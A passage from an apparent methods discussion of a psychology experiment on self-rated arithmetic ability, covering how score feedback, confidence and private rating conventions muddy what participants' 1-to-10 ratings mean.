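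Feedback has a similar problem. Someone who learns that they solved 14 of 20 sums may write 7 because 14 out of 20 is 7 out of 10, rather than because they know themselves better. They would be copying the researcher's way of using the scale. Showing people which sums they got wrong, without a total, would make this less likely, although they could still count their errors.

The experiment also can't easily separate people who are unsure but expect to be good from people who are convinced they are good. Both groups believe what they say, and both should lower their ratings after poor practice results. The convinced group should lower theirs less, but so should people who dismiss the practice sums as unrepresentative. Asking everyone for a range as well as a number would help tell the two groups apart.

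The two explanations that are hardest to separate are modesty that persists without an audience and a private rule about what the numbers mean. One person may have learned as a child never to claim more than an 8, while another uses 8 to mean "excellent". Both would rate their height freely but keep their arithmetic at 8, even when alone and paid for honesty. Both might also correctly predict that they would solve all ten sums.
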